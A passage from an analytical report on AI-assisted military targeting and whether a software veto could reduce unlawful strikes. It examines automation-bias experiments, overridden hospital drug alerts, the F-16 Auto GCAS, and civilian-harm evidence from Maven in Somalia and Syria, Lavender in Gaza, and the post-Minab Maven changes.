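| Stronger observers | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Weaker observers | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| Detector alone | – | 2.78 |

The weaker observers would have done better by copying the detector, so they must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With the detector on, they also spent less time on each picture than the stronger group, about 9 seconds against 14. The gains in sensitivity (d′) are less certain than the drop in false alarms, because direct comparisons between groups in their second session found no significant difference in d′.

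Machine assistance doesn't always improve performance. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that marks possible underwater threats. At times of day when people were alert, the software did not help them detect or classify threats better. With the software, their detection did not get worse when they were tired, but they were also more confident in their false alarms.

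### What happens to warnings in practice

Kahn and colleagues mention one military case in which a crew rejected correct information from a machine. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this with their own judgement. The Navy's inquiry described a less explicit conflict, in which the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a code used by civilian flights, while crew members reported one descending and sending a military code. The ship's computers held the correct data, but no system on board presented it as an objection to firing.

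No armed force appears to have published statistics on how often its crews override targeting warnings, but hospitals have much better records of overridden warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks for allergies, interactions and unsuitable doses, and shows a warning that the doctor can usually dismiss. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. One cause is alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many unhelpful warnings start to ignore the useful ones too.

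A high override rate isn't necessarily bad, since many of the warnings are wrong or irrelevant. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, therefore had reviewers judge whether overrides were justified. Of about 157,000 alerts, doctors overrode 53%, and the reviewers considered about half of those overrides appropriate. The average hides a striking contrast:

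| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

The doctors dismissed both kinds of alert equally often, although they were nearly always right to dismiss one kind and wrong to dismiss the other. Strike crews who behaved the same way would do no better than chance at telling good refusals from bad ones.

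Making a warning harder to dismiss does make people heed it more often, but it can also delay necessary action. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom and colleagues (2010) report a randomised trial of an alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of the nearly hard-stop alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

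This trial is probably the closest controlled comparison between something like an alert and something like a veto. The veto-like measure quadrupled compliance, but its false refusals harmed the patients it was meant to protect. A strike force would find such harm harder to detect. A hospital can follow a patient whose treatment was delayed, but nobody may ever connect a rocket attack with a launcher that was left intact because of an earlier veto.

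The comparison between doctors and crews has limits. A doctor may see dozens of alerts in a day, most of them minor, while a crew would see a refusal only when it was about to fire. Rarer and more serious warnings should attract more attention. But complying may be harder for a crew facing an enemy than for a doctor, who can cancel a prescription and choose another drug.

### A system that takes control without asking

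One military safety system avoids the problem of ignored warnings by acting without the pilot's permission. The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in its F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious from the force of a tight turn, and a spoken warning cannot help a pilot who has passed out.

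The software repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It waits until almost the last moment when an automatic recovery would still clear the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. In 2016, it saved a student pilot in Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

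The engineers designed the system knowing that fighter pilots might hate it. Their first requirement was that it do no harm, their second that it not get in the pilot's way, and their third that it prevent collisions. The system acts so late that a competent pilot flying low on purpose will almost always have pulled up already. Pilots can also override it.

Some of this would transfer to strikes. The system could abort only at the last point where the weapon can still turn away, to give the crew as much time as possible to correct the error themselves. Developers could also set the threshold for aborting so that only the clearest cases meet it.

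Other conditions that help Auto GCAS don't carry over to refusing unlawful strikes. Everyone agrees on what counts as hitting the ground, but whether a building is a lawful target can be disputed, and the answer can change when troops move in. Auto GCAS works from the aircraft's own position and speed and from terrain that rarely changes, whereas the school in Minab shows how quickly a record of a building's use can become dangerously out of date. Auto GCAS also doesn't have to deal with deception, while an enemy might well put a false emblem on an ammunition store to make a target recognition system refuse a strike.

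The most important difference between Auto GCAS and a strike veto is probably that Auto GCAS serves the pilot's own interest. It takes control for only a few seconds to protect him, and he then resumes his mission, whereas a strike veto stops the mission to protect a stranger whom the crew believes to be an enemy.

Pilots could also see that the system worked. A pilot who wakes up in a climbing aircraft knows what happened, and his colleagues can watch the recording. After a refused strike, the crew sees a building still standing, whether the refusal was right or wrong. Unless someone investigates what was inside, the crew can't learn which refusals to trust. A force that wanted crews to accept its veto as pilots accepted the system would have to investigate refused strikes and tell crews what it found.

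### When the machine stays silent

A machine that can only refuse may still encourage an attack, because a crew that knows it is running may treat the lack of a refusal as approval. Researchers call the resulting mistakes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation did not prompt them. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment couldn't measure these errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

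In the best-known test, from aviation research, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was reliable but imperfect (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. The gauges were working and visible to both groups, so many students apparently took the aid's silence to mean that they didn't need to look.

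A machine's agreement can also raise people's confidence without adding information. Holbrook's robot agreed at random, yet when it agreed, participants who kept their answer became 16 points more confident. Silence is less explicit than agreement, so its effect may be smaller, but nobody seems to have measured it for a strike decision.

Some reassurance would be justified, because in the earlier example of 1,000 planned strikes, about 1.2% of the strikes the veto lets through are mistaken, down from 5%. But if half of the mistakes come from records the machine also relies on, the figure is 3.4%. A crew can't tell which situation it is in, because the screen looks the same in both.

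Better software could make this worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a veto catch several real mistakes has good reason to trust it and less reason to keep checking.

The same thing can happen earlier, before a crew is involved. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software presents a single best target and filters out competing interpretations, so the commander never gets to weigh them. A veto at the moment of release would help little unless it could use the information that the earlier software had discarded.

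Designers could make the machine's silence less misleading by having the display list what the machine has checked. It could show, for example, that the area map is four years old, or that cloud prevented a search for emblems. Crews would still have to read the list. A simpler precaution is to require the operator to record his own identification before the machine's result appears. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a similar period of deliberation, citing work in which such measures reduced overtrust in AI advice on planning healthy meals. But their participants committed to an answer first and still gave way most of the time, so this precaution isn't enough on its own.

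### From the laboratory to combat

None of these experiments reproduced the situation in which a strike veto would matter most. Most participants judged an image or a short clip, usually alone, and none were under fire. The crew watching the convoy in Uruzgan had spent more than three hours building an explanation for what it saw and had already shared it with others. People who have committed to an explanation in front of colleagues are probably harder to persuade than a participant who made a judgment alone seconds earlier.

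Stress and time pressure could make operators either more or less likely to follow the machine. A hurried operator may accept whatever it displays, as some press reports describe officers in Gaza doing, or may override a refusal because there is no time to investigate it. Orders also affect how people respond. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a force's procedures tell its people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from any individual's bias. The same applies to refusals. In the reported account of Minab, senior officials bypassed the warnings to save time, and training the crew would not have changed that.

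The aids in several of these experiments, including the aircraft tasks and Holbrook's simulations, were also wrong about half the time. That error rate makes deference easier to measure, but we can learn little from it about a veto that only occasionally objects. A more relevant test would put whole strike teams in a simulator for several hours, with a mistake planted in some of the target files. Researchers would vary how often the machine had wrongly refused earlier strikes, and whether it showed its evidence. They would then measure how many correct refusals the teams accepted, how many wrong ones they overturned, and how carefully they checked targets when the machine didn't object.

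## What happened where targeting software was deployed

Nobody appears to have run such a test, so the evidence from real operations comes from software that finds and ranks targets, which American and Israeli forces have used for years. Journalists and monitoring groups have tried to work out whether it made civilians safer. None of these programs is known to have been able to refuse a strike, and only the newest version of Maven produces anything like an objection. This evidence therefore can't be used to estimate what share of unlawful strikes a veto would catch. It is more useful for studying displacement, because it shows what commanders did once software let them choose targets faster.

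### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to measure the effect concerns Somalia, where the United States has long bombed the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Shabibi (2026) published the analysis, *Maven's dawn*, with Airwars in November 2026, and The Intercept ran it the same day under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Its starting date is December 2017, when Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase that housed American special forces, according to a new book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

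Shabibi compared the strikes Airwars attributes to American forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The third row is deaths divided by strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
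| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

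The evidence for a higher toll per strike is statistically weak, since it compares about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) with about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would still produce a gap that wide roughly a quarter of the time. American forces struck much more often and more civilians died, but the data don't show that an individual strike became more dangerous. Nor is there any sign of the safer strikes that Maven's advocates would have predicted.

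Airwars counts alleged strikes as well as acknowledged ones. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, acknowledged 47 strikes in 2018 and 63 in 2019, a total of 110 over almost the same two years. Another force, or US forces that never announced them, may have carried out some of the other 40 or so in Airwars's count. Either way, the number of strikes rose steeply.

### The rules had already changed

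Maven arrived during a larger change in the rules for American strikes in Somalia. In March 2017, nine months earlier, President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that the designation removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, American forces could generally attack suspected al-Shabaab members before the designation only if they judged them a threat to the United States. Afterwards they could attack anyone they deemed a member, with less coordination between military and intelligence agencies.

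These changes alone would be expected to raise the number of strikes and the danger of each one. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Shabibi names all of these as contributing factors and does not claim that Maven caused the increase.

The timing suggests that the rules were the main explanation. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) describes air strikes as infrequent from 2011 until March 2017, after which the reported number rose dramatically. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in a report archived on Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the number the year before. Most of that year had passed before Maven reached Somalia. One attack that Amnesty investigated killed three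 men on 12 November 2017, a few weeks before Maven could have played any part. According to Amnesty, the men were civilians who had gone to irrigate farmland. The Intercept (2019) reports that Amnesty blamed the broader mandate for creating the conditions for such incidents.

This timing also means the "before" period includes about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones, so a comparison across December 2017 probably understates how much the rules changed.

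In 2025 Trump again lifted restrictions, this time on strikes outside declared war zones. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) cites figures from the research group New America showing that Africa Command carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, more than under Presidents Biden, Obama and Bush combined. Strikes under Biden therefore averaged fewer than 31 a year, less than half the previous record of 63, set in 2019 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*). The number of strikes rose sharply after each loosening of the rules. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed whether Maven remained in use in Somalia under Biden, but if it did, having the software was not enough to keep strikes high.

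In 2019, Africa Command attributed the earlier rise to Somali forces becoming more capable, operating at a faster pace, and using information gathered in raids to develop more targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The command also disputed how Donald Bolduc, who had headed American special operations in Africa, described the new targeting standards, but declined to give its own description for security reasons.

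Maven may still have had an effect. It was meant partly to find more targets and speed up their approval, and as Shabibi points out, the rise in strikes is consistent with those aims. The software might equally have reduced the harm caused by the looser rules. If the new rules alone would have led to civilian harm in one strike in four, and Maven lowered that to one in five, the table would show the same figures.

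To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes from the same months that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted those deaths, from more recent strikes in Yemen in 2025, but no public evidence shows whether Maven had any part in choosing either target. DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, but had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

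Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Its published reply included no figures. Google worked on Maven until 2018, when it withdrew after protests and Palantir replaced it, so the Somalia figures are a poor test of Palantir's product. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

### The vehicle at Barisha

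One strike shows in more detail what a detector can do. In October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha to capture or kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer called Barakat home from an olive press.

According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters opened fire, killing Barakat's friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had been eating pumpkin seeds and had stopped to buy coffee.

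The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but has never released the results. The deaths and Barakat's injuries are well documented, but Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, and the evidence for it comes from Manson's reporting.

If her account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. In a test of the kind described earlier in this report, the detection would have counted as a success and raised Maven's recall. But the commander could not tell from the detection who was inside, and during a raid on the most wanted man in the world, an unexpected vehicle nearby must have looked like a threat. If Maven had missed it too, the three men might well have got home.

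A better detector can increase mistaken strikes when its users assume that whatever it finds is hostile, because it gives them more possible targets without improving their ability to tell civilians from fighters.

The same detection could also have served as a warning. Lewis and Ilachinski's alert for transient civilians would need this ability to notice a car that busy observers had missed. But for the detection to protect anyone at Barisha, the software would have had to flag the car as possible civilian traffic, and someone would have had to look again before calling in the helicopters. Maven gave the commander a location, which he had to interpret himself.

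### Lavender and the 20-second review

Israel has used targeting software on a much larger scale in Gaza since October 2023. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, revealed the best-known system, which has the same name. The system ranks people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) summarises reporting by *The Guardian* that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

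The details come from six Israeli intelligence officials who spoke anonymously. They said that in the early weeks the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man (Longreads, 2024). The officers knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

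That 10% appears to be the share of people on the list who didn't belong there, which would mean a precision of about 90%. This is a different measure from the error rates discussed earlier. If the 10% held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* adds that the figure measures errors against the system's own lax criteria. Some of the people the system marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, and the figure doesn't show whether the law allowed an attack on them. It also leaves out family members and neighbours who died beside a target, because their deaths are collateral harm.

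The review was a kind of refusal function, performed by an officer instead of a machine. Its catch rate must have been very low, because an officer who checks only that the target is a man can catch only the cases in which the software has marked a woman, and would approve every civilian man on the list. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five 40-hour weeks.

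The checking also seems to have weakened with time. An officer identified as B. said that staff at first made checks "to ensure that the machine didn't get confused", but came to rely on the automatic system, according to Common Dreams. This looks like the automation bias found in laboratory studies. However, the large experiment with Israeli personnel described earlier found that they trusted software less than they trusted human intelligence officers. Orders may explain the difference. Whatever an officer thinks of the software, he has little reason to examine any one name if his superiors have approved the list in advance and he expects many more names that day.

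The army did not deny that Lavender exists, but it rejects this account of how officers use it. It told reporters that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of press reports, says the army also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before a strike. The claim that people make the key decisions is compatible with the officers' account, because a person who approves a name after 20 seconds has still formally decided. The two accounts conflict over how carefully people reviewed the targets, and the army could help settle this by publishing how long reviews took and how many names reviewers rejected.

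The reports that Sumability summarises also say that the army preferred to use unguided bombs, which do more indiscriminate damage, against people it took to be junior militants. This is the closest thing in the public record to displacement into cruder weapons. A plausible reason is that software can produce far more low-ranking targets than a commander is willing to strike with guided bombs. But the sources don't establish that the army chose unguided bombs because it used Lavender, and the army says it weighs both operational and humanitarian considerations when it chooses munitions.

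#### Later findings

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German news site Netzpolitik, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues more broadly that AI produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

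*İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, relays some of Ben Daniel's evidence. Two days into the bombing, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the army had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and told him to flatten buildings with whatever he had. According to the article, the AI systems came into use after this. By day 35, the army said it had hit 15,000 targets.

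These numbers only partly fit the claim about speed. The army hit 750 targets a day in the first two days and about 410 a day over the next 33. So if the software came in when the article says, it didn't raise the daily rate above that of the first two days. It may have kept the rate from collapsing once the army had used up the targets it had prepared before the war, which would matter just as much for the total. The total of 15,000 was about twice the number of attacks in the entire 51-day Gaza war of 2014.

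The cabinet exchange, if accurate, also points to a cause other than software, since a government that wanted 5,000 targets in two days would probably have found a way to bomb more even without Lavender. Nobody can say how many of the deaths in Gaza the software accounts for, because there is no comparable campaign without it and the army's tolerance for civilian deaths also changed. The reporting gives good reason to think that a large supply of targets and weak review are dangerous together. If such a system had a veto, the same commanders could lower its sensitivity or order staff to ignore it.

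### What changed in Maven after Minab

The version of Maven that American forces have used since the Minab school strike is probably the closest thing to a refusal function now in the field. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg report, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

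This is an alert in the terms used here. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own and that commanders still decide. It also can't correct the authoritative intelligence databases when it finds a mistake in them.

The open-source information is the most promising of the changes. Maven draws on military databases, such as those of the Defense Intelligence Agency, to generate targets (Defense One, 2026). Public maps and satellite images provide an independent source to compare with those databases.

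The restriction on correcting the database is worrying because it can leave a known error in place. If Maven flags a building as a school and an analyst agrees, the target may come off today's list while the entry stays wrong. The next planner to use that entry then depends on the software to flag the error again and on another analyst to agree. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab failed to reach planners in much the same way. There is a reasonable argument for the restriction, since software that could rewrite the database could also introduce errors on a large scale. But the software could avoid both problems by automatically sending each flag to whoever maintains the entry, with a deadline for a reply. Whether the new procedures include anything like this isn't public.

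The alert alone also cannot prevent people from overriding it. Before Minab, senior officials reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If so, that failure lay in how people responded to a warning, and a more accurate warning would address only part of it.

No outcome data seem to be available, such as how many targets the new version has flagged, how many of those flags analysts upheld, how many strikes went ahead anyway, and what investigators later found at the sites. Even with such data, the Iran campaign may not be a good trial. American forces hit 13,000 targets in its first 38 days, so if the changes came later than that, most of the strikes had already happened. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could lead to another such error, according to The Yeshiva World.

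### More strikes, fewer checks

The Iran campaign is the clearest example of how many strikes such software can support. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. In a speech covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield." Maven had about 50,000 users in January and now has more than 100,000.

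Defenders of the software say that speed and care go together. Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, said AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said people would remember the war as the first large combat operation that AI had made "substantially more productive" (Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War* (2026)). An analyst who no longer has to copy coordinates between eight systems could use the time saved for checking. But both men described output, and neither gave a figure for mistaken strikes or civilian deaths.

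Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check whether a target was legitimate. He warned that because the software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can have outsized effects. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made similar points. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These are informed opinions, and no published study has measured how review time affects mistakes in combat.

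Speed could also affect the quality of targets. In July, Admiral Cooper reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A force in that position can stop, hit the same places again or look for less certain targets. The example in the earlier section showed how quickly looking for less certain targets could cancel the benefit of a veto. No public evidence shows which option American commanders chose.

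Strikes in Somalia rose by 139% between Airwars' two periods. By the break-even formula, an increase of that size would lead to more mistaken strikes overall unless a safeguard averted at least about 58% of them. The looser rules are a likelier cause of the increase than the software, but a software veto could make such loosening easier to defend. A minister who wants to drop a near-certainty rule could point to software that supposedly catches the errors. This is conjecture, as no official is known to have made that argument about a refusal function.

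#### The people who would have checked

Someone has to investigate an alert, and the Pentagon has cut the staff best suited to the job. In 2022 it launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Allam writes that one of its senior advisers, Wes Bryant, was a former special operations targeting specialist, and that his supervisor was a veteran strike-team targeter who had also investigated war crimes for the United Nations. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, months before the war with Iran. According to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, it also lowered the level of authority required for lethal force, broadened the categories of target and fired inspectors general.

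Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. They may be right, but several of them presumably worked on the programme, which had not been fully implemented. The timing also does not show that software displaced these people. The administration's stated priority was "lethality", and nobody has produced a document proposing that Maven take over the centre's work.

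Whatever their motive, the cuts matter for a refusal function because people have to review its objections. The veto in the earlier example refuses 135 of every 1,000 planned strikes, so it would have raised 135 objections on a day like the first one in Iran. If each took an hour to investigate, reviewing them would have taken 17 people a full eight-hour shift, and 95 of the 135 would have been false. Planners could have dealt with many of the objections before the war, since most early targets were presumably fixed sites. Once the fighting starts, a command without spare reviewers has to delay strikes or dismiss objections unread.

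Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the CNA report, told O'Connor he thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides, because without that check a force can't know if its tools are making things better or worse. He also said that developers don't supply features that prevent civilian harm because militaries rarely ask for them. The changes to Maven after Minab are a partial exception, but they were made only after more than 100 children had died.

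#### Who answers for a mistake

Software can also change who takes the blame. After Lavender became public, the Israeli army emphasised that people make the decisions. The Pentagon says the same of Maven, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault at Minab. These statements may all be accurate, but together they leave responsibility with an officer who may have had very little time and no practical way to question what the software showed. Mysyshyn told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued that policymakers should ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards, which is harder with complex statistical software.

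Ben Daniel's argument about Gaza suggests that a long list of individual approvals can make mass bombing look lawful. A refusal function could strengthen that impression by adding a record that software checked each target and raised no objection. Lawyers could cite the record as evidence of a feasible precaution, even if the software had relied on the same outdated files as everyone else. But a log of objections would also make some officers easier to hold to account, because it would show that they went ahead after a warning. This depends on who can read the log. The public learned of the bypassed warnings before Minab only from anonymous sources.

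Governments met in November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, but their working definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which would exclude Maven. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, points out that the United States has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Without such an audit, an outsider can't tell whether a mistaken strike went ahead because the software gave no warning or because someone dismissed the warning.
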